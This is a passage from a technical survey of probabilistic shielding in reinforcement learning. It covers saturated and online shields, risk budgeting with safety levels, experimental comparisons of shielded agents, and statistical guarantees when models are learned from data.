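A saturated shield is a safe shield that can't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. For the two rooms, one saturated shield allows the harmful action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. A third allows it in both rooms, but with probability at most 0.5. The designer has to choose among them, and each choice blocks some safe policies. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but for models with loops the proof doesn't include a method for constructing one.

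Their practical method approaches a saturated shield step by step, starting from a log of the agent's behaviour:

1. Begin with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a choice from the log, together with the history that led to it.
3. Compute the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield allowed this choice as well.
4. Add the choice if that risk is within the threshold, and otherwise leave it out.

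The shield is safe at every stage, but which actions it blocks depends on their order in the log. In the two rooms, the first harmful action in the log uses up the whole allowance, so the shield then blocks the other one.

This is the offline version. An online version starts without a log and updates the shield after each run, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next run on. Updating during a run would be unsafe, because on the first run of an agent following policy C, the shield would approve the harmful action in whichever room the agent entered, and the agent's risk would be 1. A memoryless version makes one decision per state regardless of history, so it needs less data and is close to the permissive controllers of Dräger and colleagues.

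### Experiments on four models

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a small and a large drone-delivery task, and a power-management problem in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out. The models have between 15 and about 87,000 states. They ran three agents on each model. A greedy agent ignored safety, a timid one had been trained to prefer safe choices, and a third chose at random. With three thresholds for each model, this makes 36 combinations.

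The additive delta-shield exceeded the threshold in 12 of them. The table shows the risk under each shield and the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged, but omits the classical shield's risk because it was always zero.

| Model and agent | Threshold | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive delta-shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, greedy | 0.01 | 0.479 | 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79% |
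| Power, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% |
| Power, greedy | 0.2 | 0.479 | 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% |
| Corridor, timid | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 41% |
| Small drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% |
| Large drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% |
| Small drone task, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 72% | 0.052, 84% | 0, 72% |

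The additive delta-shield often allowed either everything or no more than the classical shield, as it would for the corridor robot. It had no effect on the greedy power-management agent at any of the three thresholds. But in the last two rows, it stayed within the threshold and allowed more than the online shield did. Nothing guaranteed this in advance, so a designer would have to check the result for each agent.

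The online figures probably exaggerate the contrast slightly, because they come from simulated runs of 50 steps, whereas the delta-shield figures come from model checking. The optimistic shield left nearly all of the greedy power-management agent's choices unchanged, yet its simulated risk was about 0.165 instead of 0.479, most likely because the runs were cut short. The offline shield is a fairer comparison because Heck and colleagues could model-check it. At the three thresholds, its risks were 0.010, 0.050 and 0.097, and it left 79%, 85% and 91% of choices unchanged. The online shield's safety follows from a proof, so it doesn't depend on the simulations.

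The pessimistic shield was of little use because it allowed hardly anything that the classical shield blocked. The online method approves one history at a time, which barely helps the random drone agent because it seldom repeats a long history. The memoryless shield left 81% of that agent's choices unchanged, with a risk of 0.027. But it allowed only 16% of the greedy agent's choices on the large drone task, the same as the classical shield.

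The computation was fast enough for many uses. On a single processor core, the online shield handled 700 to 1,800 choices per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. Longer runs slow the online shield down, to about 300 choices per second on the small drone task with runs of 200 steps. None of the shields increased memory use by more than 500 MB. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data.

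### Letting the agent divide up its risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach, in which the agent has to budget its own risk. They add a number to each state, called the safety level, which is the most risk that the agent may still take from there. It starts at the threshold $\lambda$. At every step, the agent chooses an action and also a safety level $q(s')$ for each possible next state $s'$. The shield enforces two rules:

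- The average of the next levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current level.
- No level is lower than $\beta(s')$, an upper bound on the lowest possible risk from that state.

The second rule ensures that the agent can always stay within its allowance. It also gives every harmful state a safety level of 1, since the risk there is already 1. The safety level therefore works like a supermartingale certificate, so the probability of harm is at most the starting level, $\lambda$.

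On the delivery route, the agent starts with a level of 0.2. The first shortcut leads to harm, which has a level of 1, with probability 0.1. If the agent takes it, the level $q$ for the second stage must therefore satisfy $0.1 + 0.9q \le 0.2$, so $q \le 0.111$. That is enough for the detour but not for another shortcut, which needs 0.19. If the agent takes the first detour instead, it keeps the full 0.2, which is enough for the second shortcut. The shield therefore allows a shortcut at either stage but not both.

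The bound $\beta$ must be at least as high as the true minimum risk, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute it with interval iteration instead of ordinary value iteration. They also prove that if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under the shield earns the highest reward of any policy that meets the threshold. If $\beta$ is slightly too high, the loss in reward shrinks to zero as $\beta$ approaches the true minimum risk, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold.

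This method suits models that are too large for linear programming. The shield only needs the safety-relevant part of the model in advance, and a learning algorithm can do the rest. In one test on a version of Pac-Man, that part had more than 100,000 states. However, the agent has more to learn because it has to choose safety levels as well as actions.

### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

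Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend this shield to models whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in given sets. They describe it as sound and optimal, meaning that every policy it admits is safe and that it admits every safe policy. These properties resemble the two that no shield can combine, but their definitions differ in two ways.

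The first difference is that the newer shield receives more information. In the theorem, a shield's inputs are the history and the proposed choice of action, while the newer shield also receives the safety levels. In the two rooms, an agent following policy A can assign a level of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, and one following policy B can do the reverse. An agent following policy C would need a level of 1 in both rooms, but the average would then exceed 0.5, so the shield blocks it. The proof of the theorem relied on policies A and C looking identical in the left room. Here they can't, because policy A's levels also show how much risk the agent has reserved for the right room.

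The definitions also differ in what it means to admit a policy. For Heck and colleagues, a permissive shield leaves a safe policy unchanged. The optimality theorem in the 2026 paper guarantees that, for every safe policy, some way of choosing actions and levels within the rules earns as much reward, or almost as much if $\beta$ is not exact. It doesn't guarantee that the shield would accept the original policy without any levels.

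Suitable levels always exist for a safe policy if $\beta$ is exact, because the agent can assign each next state its policy's risk from there. These risks average to the policy's current risk, and none is below the minimum. But calculating them requires knowing what the policy would do in every situation it might reach, including those the current run never enters.

An agent trained with the shield can learn to choose its levels along with its actions. For a finished agent from another developer, someone would have to compute the levels by model checking its policy, which would already show whether the policy was safe. The designer could instead fix a rule for dividing the allowance, but then the levels depend only on the history, and the impossibility theorem applies again. For example, a rule that gives both rooms a level of 0.5 would block policies A and B, although both are safe.

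## Experiments that train agents with a model checker

The theorems about shields put a bound on how much harm a protected agent can do, but they don't show how well the agent learns its task or how it behaves if somebody later removes the shield. To find out, researchers train similar agents with and without a model checker's help and compare them. The comparison is fair only if the agents differ in nothing else. The number of training runs also matters, because results vary by chance from one run to the next. So does when the researchers count accidents, because an agent that is safe at the end of training may have had thousands of accidents along the way, which would be dangerous if it trained on a road instead of in a simulator.

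### Counterexamples as training data

Raviv and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, use model checkers to teach an agent instead of restricting it. Their agent learns to cross Frozen Lake by Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. Training and checking alternate:

1. Train the agent with Q-learning for a number of rounds.
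2. Use PRISM to compute the probability that the stochastic policy reaches the goal.
3. Make a "greedy" copy of the policy, which always takes the action with the highest value in the table.
4. Ask an ordinary model checker, one without probabilities, whether the greedy copy reaches the goal from every possible start.
5. If it doesn't, take the counterexample, a run in which the copy fails, and use it as an "expert trajectory" to guide further learning.
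6. Repeat until PRISM's probability exceeds a chosen threshold or the rounds run out.

PRISM therefore handles prediction, and the ordinary model checker helps with control. This division makes sense because an ordinary model checker can produce a single run that breaks a requirement, but when a policy breaks a probability limit, the violation usually can't be traced to one run.

Step 5 is puzzling because an expert normally demonstrates success, and a counterexample to "the policy reaches the goal" is a failure. The paper doesn't explain how the agent learns from that failure. One way to get a successful run would be to use the model checker to test the claim that the goal is unreachable, since any counterexample would be a path to the goal.

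The researchers tested the method on 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 grids. Agents trained with plain Q-learning had almost no chance of reaching the goal. Agents that also received trajectories from the model checker did clearly better under every setting of the learning algorithm tested, although their advantage shrank as the randomness increased. The results appear only in a graph, which shows no probability of success above about one half and omits the plain agents because their results were close to zero.

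This is weak evidence for model checking in particular, because plain Q-learning is easy to beat on this task. In the usual version of Frozen Lake, the only reward is at the goal, which is at least 38 moves from the start on the larger grid. An agent that explores at random will hardly ever get there, so a few good examples from any source, such as a simple route planner, might have helped just as much. Raviv and colleagues didn't test that, and they don't state how many times they trained each agent. They also don't give the highest probability of success any policy could achieve on these grids, which PRISM can compute, so we can't tell whether a success rate of one half is poor or close to the best possible.

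The experiment measured success at reaching a goal, not safety, and did not count how often the agents fell into the water during training. PRISM's figure for the final policy is exact for the model, but the method does not guarantee that the figure will be high. The greedy copy could also pass its test while the stochastic policy fails, as in Crazy Climber. Raviv and colleagues say the work is in its initial stages.

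### Training behind a shield

Most other experiments use the model checker to build a shield, then train the agent with the shield in place. Alshiekh and colleagues did this for robots on a grid, a car driving around a block, a water tank and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. For the tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car learned faster and never crashed. In Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of its two safety rules without affecting the score.

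Jansen and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm with and without their delta-shield on Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The figures are averages over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
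| 17×10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield looked only ten steps ahead, but three or four ghosts can take longer than that to surround Pac-Man. In the largest maze, the shield kept Pac-Man alive long enough to score well, but Pac-Man never won. In a second experiment, a forklift had to avoid other vehicles in a warehouse. Shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

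These scores come from games played with the shield on, so they reflect both the shield's protection and what the agent learned. Even an agent that learned nothing would survive longer with the shield than without it.

Few reinforcement learning researchers have repeated such experiments. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this mainly to a lack of software connecting shields to the usual training programs. With their Python library, users can build a shield in a few lines of code, for example one that blocks any action with more than a 5% risk of harm within 15 steps. Users have to supply a model of the environment, except for the simple grid worlds that come with the library, where the software writes the model automatically.

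### Learning the shield during training

Computing a shield normally requires knowing the transition probabilities in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. A Q-learning agent starts behind a very cautious shield. After every 1,000 episodes (complete runs of the task), a program estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience, and PRISM uses the estimates to compute a new shield.

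The researchers tested 21 configurations in five environments and repeated each run 100 times. After training, they used PRISM to compute how likely each final policy was to have an unsafe episode. The effects were largest in "crossroads" and "gravity". In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and one that gives more reward but becomes dangerous later. In "gravity", it collects rewards close to a gravity well that can pull it in.

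| Agent | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield looking 6 steps ahead | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Shield looking 50 steps ahead | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Shield looking 100 steps ahead | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The unshielded agents received a large penalty for accidents, but the more frequent rewards outweighed it. In gravity, the 100-step shield prevented nearly all of the unsafe episodes but reduced the agent's reward by almost three quarters. A shield computed from the true probabilities was about as safe, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe, and allowed a reward of 19.86. Much of the loss in reward therefore came from not knowing the probabilities. In crossroads, a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead had no effect on the final policy because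 the danger was too far away.

With the 100-step shield, 3.6% and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe in two of the other environments, but 8.3% were unsafe in a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision. The 8.3% is above the 5% limit that the shield applied to individual actions. Like the delta-shield, the 100-step shield does not account for risks that the agent has already taken. It also allows actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one when no action meets the limit.

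In most environments, the agent had about as many accidents during training with the learned shield as with a shield computed from the true probabilities. The agent took a random action 5% of the time, and the researchers deliberately exempted these actions from the shield. When they restricted the random actions to those the shield allowed, the agent failed to discover better routes in two of the environments. A cautious shield doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from untried ones, so improving it requires taking some risk.

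A small risk per episode adds up over a long training run. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, a 2025 paper on shields that adjust to their environment, bounds the total risk by multiplying the risk allowed per episode by the number of episodes. Using this bound to keep the chance of any accident in 10,000 episodes below 1% would require a limit of one in a million per episode.

Other shields rely on a simulation of the agent's surroundings, called a world model, that the agent learns from experience. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) reports that, in a grid world, a shielded agent committed about one seventh as many violations after training as an unshielded one and earned more reward. On a fixed grid, the shielded agent still averaged up to one violation per episode. The shield was off at the start of training, then on in every third episode, later in every second,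 and permanently after 30 episodes. Such a shield can't protect the agent while the world model is too poor to predict danger.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where nobody has prior knowledge of the environment. Its post-shield uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, to recognise risky behaviour, and adjusts its safety threshold as the agent learns. This makes shielding possible when there is no model to check, but without a model, the shield's decisions don't come with a computed probability of harm.

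### Separate shields for several agents

A single shield for a group of agents soon becomes too large to compute as the group grows. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) give each agent its own shield, and the agents don't have to communicate. Their main example is a line of ten cars in which nine learn to follow the car in front as closely as possible without hitting it. Each car's shield is computed on the assumption that the car behind won't run into it, and the shield of the car behind guarantees this.

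The researchers stopped computing a joint shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. Computing a shield for one car took 6.5 seconds, and all nine cars could use copies of it. These are classical shields, which allow no risk, and the shielded cars never crashed in the evaluation.

The researchers trained the shielded cars one at a time and compared them with unshielded cars trained by MAPPO, a widely used method for training several agents at once. They repeated every experiment ten times. The score, where lower is better, is the total distance between cars over 100 seconds, plus a penalty of 1,600 for every unsafe step the MAPPO cars took.

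| Training method | Ten cars: lowest cost | Chemical plant: lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded, one agent at a time | 26,435 | 172 |
| Shielded, all agents together | little better than random (71,871) | 292 |
| Unshielded MAPPO | 16,854 | 291 |

The best MAPPO cars followed one another more closely than the shielded cars did, but they risked crashing. Other MAPPO runs often had costs above 100,000, mainly because of penalties, and many of their episodes were still unsafe after training. In the second example, ten units of a chemical plant had to avoid overflowing or running dry while buying as little material as possible. The shielded units had lower costs in this example too.

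The shielded and unshielded agents used different learning algorithms, so these results don't isolate the effect of the shield. In the plant, shielded agents trained together did no better than MAPPO, which suggests that the gain came from training one agent at a time. The shields contributed indirectly by guaranteeing that each unit wouldn't run dry, which let the units that depended on it learn without allowing for its mistakes.

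### Whether shielding speeds up learning

A shield can speed up learning by preventing early accidents that would cut an episode short. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested this on six tasks in which the agent can't see its whole environment. In a maze of traps, an unshielded agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps. With a shield, the same agent can't crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps on average, so it finds the reward early and often enough for a learning algorithm to learn from it. Shielded agents learned faster on most of the tasks.

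One exception was a task in which the agent had to escape from a faster robot. The shield made little difference there because it seldom intervened, and the actions it blocked were unlikely to cause a collision. Since a shield keeps an agent away from danger but doesn't lead it towards its goal, a random agent reached the exit in only about 8% of runs even with the shield.

How researchers measure training time also affects the result. Shielded episodes last longer because fewer of them end in an accident, so each one contains more experience. For this reason, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts steps instead of episodes. In its experiments, two snakes compete for apples, and the shield protects one from collisions. The shielded snake still earned more reward throughout training when the researchers counted steps. Carr and colleagues counted episodes for their main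 algorithm, which probably exaggerated the benefit of shielding, but shielding also helped algorithms whose training they measured in steps.

Shielding can slow learning by blocking actions that would earn reward. When the snake's shield blocked every move with a collision risk above 1%, the snake missed apples that it could probably have taken safely, and its opponent sometimes won by eating faster. Changing the shield during training slows learning further, because the agent has to adapt to new restrictions. In three of the five environments in the 2026 study by Brorholt and colleagues, reward dropped when the shield changed and recovered later. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced the final reward in the gravity environment from 12.92 to −2.32.

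The evidence therefore suggests that shielding speeds up learning when early accidents are common and the shield comes from an accurate model, but it doesn't show that shielded agents generally end up with better policies. The baseline also matters, because an agent with a badly chosen penalty is easy to beat. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make a stricter comparison by including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two algorithms designed to keep costs within a limit.

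### Removing the shield after training

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) states that the shield may be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that it has to stay because of how the agent learns. When a post-shield replaces an unsafe action, the learning algorithm can credit the unsafe action with the reward that the replacement earned, which gives the agent no incentive to stop proposing it. Penalising the unsafe proposal instead doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. An agent behind a pre-shield never tries the blocked actions, so it learns nothing about their consequences.

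In the snake experiments, the researchers trained four snakes for the same number of steps, then played 1,000 games with each, both with and without a shield. Two of the snakes received a penalty whenever the shield blocked an action.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with 1% limit, and penalties | 776 | 919 |
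| Shield with 50% limit, and penalties | 741 | 925 |

When the snakes played without a shield, the one trained without a shield won most often. The gap between 870 and 698 wins is far too large to be due to luck in the games, but each row describes only one trained snake, so another training run might give a different gap. A second kind of snake, trained on a different map to avoid its opponent, showed the same pattern.

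All four snakes did about equally well with a shield. At least in this game, then, adding a shield after training works about as well as training with one. The benefit of training with the shield was that the snake had fewer accidents while it learned.

Carr and colleagues report a more favourable result. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation, and averaged the number of violations over the six tasks.

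| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the gradual version, the shield acts with a probability that falls from 1 to 0, so the agent makes a few mistakes at a time and learns from them. The shield still prevented some violations during training, so the five violations after training are a better measure of what the agent learned than the 27 during it. Even the agents that lost their shield suddenly had about half as many violations afterwards as those that never had one.

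The snakes took their final test without the shield and without any further training, whereas Carr and colleagues' agents continued training without full protection. Those whose shield was removed all at once had 1,867 violations as they kept learning. Rewards in Carr and colleagues' tasks were also rare, and agents without a shield struggled to find them, so those agents were a weak baseline.

Neither study supports removing a shield from a trained agent on the assumption that the agent has learned to be safe. Agents whose shields were removed gradually came close to behaving safely, but they still committed violations both during and after training, so gradual removal suits tasks where an occasional accident is tolerable. If the model is small enough, the designer can use COOL-MC to compute how risky the agent would be without the shield before switching it off.

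## Guarantees when the model is learned from data

COOL-MC can compute how risky an agent would be without its shield only if the user supplies the transition probabilities. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for a robot among people or a drone in gusty wind. An engineer can instead estimate the risk by running the agent many times and counting how often it does harm, or by counting individual transitions and building a model from them. Both methods give a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which states a margin of error and how confident we can be that the estimate falls within it.

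Parker (2025), in *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*, separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true model, from the randomness in the model itself. Tossing a fair coin many times doesn't make the next toss easier to predict. If a coin has either two heads or two tails and we don't know which, the first toss is just as hard to predict, but after it we know the result of every later toss. More data reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

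### Counting failures in simulated runs

Statistical model checking simulates $n$ independent runs and uses the fraction that end in harm, $\hat p$, as an estimate of the true risk $p$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how often the estimate is wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the permitted probability of a wrong estimate, gives

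$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

An error of 0.01 at 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) requires $n$ to be about 18,400 runs. The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula, so the method works for models too large to store. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only about four times as many.

A confidence level above 95% is usually worthwhile. At 95%, the interval may miss the true risk for one data set in twenty, and the true risk could then have any value. A limit of 1% with 95% confidence therefore allows a total probability of harm of up to $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01$, or almost 6%.

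An error of 0.01 is too large for estimating small risks. Suppose the half-fast agent, whose true risk is 0.84%, does harm in 155 of 18,445 runs. Hoeffding's interval runs from 0 to 1.84%, so we can't tell from it whether the agent meets a 1% limit. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of harmful runs, runs from 0.71% to 0.98% and shows that the agent meets the limit. Hoeffding's interval is wider because its width is the same for every risk, so it has to be wide enough for a risk of 50%, where estimates vary most.

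An agent with risk $p$ of causing harm in each run gets through $n$ runs without harm with probability $(1-p)^n$. At a risk of one in a million, this probability falls to 5% after about three million runs, so it takes that many harm-free runs to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below one in a million. If one of the runs ends in harm, the same claim takes about 4.7 million runs.

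These figures assume that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. A tester might instead check after every run and stop as soon as the results seem to support a risk of at most 1% at 95% confidence, which takes 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. This gives an agent with a true risk of 1.1% many chances to pass, so it passes more than 7% of the time instead of at most 5%. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by using slightly wider intervals that hold for all sample sizes at once. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies confidence sequences to MDPs.

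*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) uses Bayesian statistics instead. The method starts by treating every probability of safety between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After $s$ safe runs and $v$ harmful ones, the probability of safety has a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $v+1$. The confidence that the agent meets a requirement is the share of this distribution above the required probability. For example, 298 safe runs and no harmful ones give 95% confidence that the agent is safe with probability at least 99%. During training, the learning algorithm puts more weight on reward when this confidence is high and more on safety when it is low.

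The test accepts a policy once the confidence that it meets the requirement reaches a chosen level, and rejects it once the confidence that it doesn't reaches that level. With a 99% requirement and a 95% confidence level, the test would reject every policy after its first run. Before any runs, 99% of the distribution lies below the requirement, and one safe run lowers that share only to 98%, still above the 95% needed to reject. A tester with such a strict requirement needs different starting assumptions or a minimum number of runs.

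Simulating whole runs also tests only one policy at a time. To check every policy, or to find a better one, engineers need to estimate the probability of each transition.

### From transition counts to a robust MDP

In an example from Parker, someone observes the same action in the same state 1,000 times. It leads to one state 210 times and to another 790 times, so the estimated probabilities are 0.21 and 0.79. With $N$ observations, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

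$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

which is 0.043 here at 95% confidence. Repeating this for every state and action produces an interval MDP, the simplest kind of robust MDP. All the intervals must hold at once, so the engineer divides $\delta$ among them. With 1,000 transitions, this makes each interval about 1.7 times as wide.

Now suppose the developers of the software agent don't know how often fast steps cause slips. They have observed 600 fast steps, of which 62 led to Near-error, and the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.08 to 0.13. For simplicity, assume that they know the other probabilities, except that Done takes up the difference. If a fast step causes a slip with probability $s$, an agent that always goes fast and repairs does harm with probability

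$$x_W = \frac{s}{9(1-s)}$$

The resulting probability is between 0.97% and 1.66%, so the data neither confirm nor refute that the agent meets a 1% limit. An ordinary model checker given the point estimate $62/600$ for $s$, the probability that a fast step causes a slip, would return 1.28% and report a violation, without indicating that the evidence is inconclusive. The agent meets the limit only if $s$ is at most 0.0826. If one fast step in ten continued to cause a slip, about 1,100 observations would be enough to refute the claim that the agent meets the limit.

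In a larger model, the worst case depends on many intervals together. Robust value iteration finds it by adding a maximum to the Bellman equations:

$$x_s = \min_a \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} P(s')\,x_{s'}$$

The set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains all the transition probabilities that fit the intervals. For each action, the algorithm gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state. For a fast step, the lowest probabilities of Done, Work and Near-error are 0.77, 0.10 and 0.08. The remaining 0.05 all goes to Near-error, raising its probability to 0.13. Parker notes that PRISM supports this method.

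The algorithm picks the worst case for each state and action separately. If a single unknown affects many of them, such as an ocean current pushing an underwater vehicle, the worst cases may never occur together. The bound on the risk is still valid but higher than necessary.

Robust synthesis finds policies that meet the limit for every value in the intervals. The table shows the largest probability of going fast that keeps the worst-case risk at 1%, for an agent that always repairs. The last column assumes the true probability of a slip is 0.10.

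| Slips observed | Interval for a slip | Probability of going fast | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 in 600 | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.44 | 1.65 |
| 600 in 6,000 | 0.093 to 0.108 | 0.59 | 1.56 |
| 6,000 in 60,000 | 0.098 to 0.102 | 0.65 | 1.52 |
| Known exactly | 0.10 | 0.68 | 1.51 |

More data therefore makes the controller more permissive, although most of the gain comes early.

Some methods use narrower intervals and give up the guarantee. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses "linearly updating intervals", which start from a prior interval that counts as a certain number of observations. If the prior runs from 0 to 1 and counts as ten observations, then after 62 slips in 600 steps the new interval runs from $62/610$ to $72/610$, or 0.102 to 0.118. This is a third as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval, but it misses the true value of 0.10. *Certifiably Robust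 Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) confirms that a model learned this way isn't guaranteed to contain the true one.

### How small errors in a model add up

Small errors in the transition probabilities can cause a large error in the risk, especially when runs are long. Suppose that each step ends the run successfully with probability 0.001, causes harm with probability 0.001 and otherwise changes nothing, so the risk of harm is 50%. If the learned probabilities are 0.0015 for success and 0.0005 for harm, the computed risk is 25%.

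Missing a transition is worse. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 observed steps include no harm, in which case the observed frequencies give an estimated risk of zero. Laplace smoothing prevents this by adding a small amount to the count of every possible transition, but it requires knowing which transitions are possible.

For Markov chains, there is a general limit on how far these errors can grow. Call a state undecided if harm hasn't happened there but is still possible later. Suppose that the learned chain has the same possible transitions as the true one and that, in each state, the errors in the transition probabilities add up to at most $\eta$. Let $C_\ell$ be the probability of leaving the undecided states within $\ell$ steps, from whichever undecided state makes this least likely. This is the conditioning number. Whenever it is positive, the two chains' probabilities of harm satisfy

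$$|x_{\text{true}} - x_{\text{learned}}| \le \frac{\ell\,\eta}{C_\ell}$$

The bound follows from dividing the runs into blocks of $\ell$ steps. Each block adds an error of at most $\ell\eta$, and at least a fraction $C_\ell$ of the runs undecided at its start are settled by its end. Only the remaining runs can add further error, so the total is at most $\ell\eta\,(1 + (1-C_\ell) + (1-C_\ell)^2 + \dots)$, which equals the bound.

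In the example with slow progress, $\ell = 1$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $C_1 = 0.002$. The bound is 0.5, twice the actual error of 0.25. The software agent finishes much sooner. If it always goes fast and repairs, $C_2 = 0.82$, so the bound is $2.4\eta$. Mistaking a slip probability of 0.13 for 0.10 gives $\eta = 0.06$ and a bound of 15 percentage points, but the risk changes by only 0.43 points. Robust value iteration is much more precise here because it calculates how the errors affect this requirement.

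The general bound is useful when engineers haven't chosen the requirements yet. It still holds if the learned and true chains are swapped, so engineers can compute the conditioning number from the learned chain and continue sampling until the bound is small enough. With the chosen confidence, the learned chain then gives nearly correct probabilities for all requirements in CTL, the older logic on which PCTL is based. This PAC guarantee requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

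No finite amount of data can give the same guarantee for all LTL requirements, because they can describe runs of any length. Suppose someone estimates that a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.501. An enormous LTL formula could require at least 5,005,000 heads in ten million tosses. The true probability of that many heads is 0.08%, but the learned model gives 99.92%.

Engineers who care about only one requirement often need much less data. For example, they may only want to know the probability that a machine fails before it returns to its starting state. If they build a chain from the observed frequencies, the chain's probability of failure is exactly the fraction of observed runs that failed. Learning a chain for this requirement therefore takes no more runs than statistical model checking.

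### Building shields from estimated models

Three studies from 2026 build shields from interval MDPs, using data from different sources. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, May 2026) uses a fixed log of an earlier policy's behaviour. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (June 2026) use a simulator to learn the intervals for their shield with safety levels. Brorholt and colleagues (August 2026) update their shield from the agent's own experience during training.

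| | Galesloot and colleagues | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Brorholt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Log of an earlier policy | Simulator that can start in any state | The agent's own training |
| Known in advance | Unsafe states, target states, possible transitions | Safety requirement, and either the possible transitions or a minimum probability for them | Safe states, possible transitions |
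| Intervals | Hoeffding, 90% confidence overall | Clopper-Pearson, 95% overall | Linearly updating by default, no PAC guarantee |
| Accounts for risks already taken | No | Yes | No |
| Tests | 4 benchmarks, 1,000 repetitions | 6 environments, 3 repetitions | 5 environments, 100 repetitions |

All three need some prior knowledge because a transition that has never occurred could be impossible or just rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can use a minimum transition probability instead of a list of possible transitions. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, and the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to more than 99%, then no other next state is possible. When an action always leads to the same state, establishing this takes about 370 observations at 95% confidence. Ruling out overlooked transitions throughout their Pac-Man model,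 which has 4,624 states, would take about 2,200 observations of each such action.

The studies also guarantee different things. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the total risk of a run. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with at least 90% confidence, each allowed action has a risk within the limit if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Under their guarantee, the risks of several allowed actions can still add up to more than the limit, as on the delivery route with two shortcuts.

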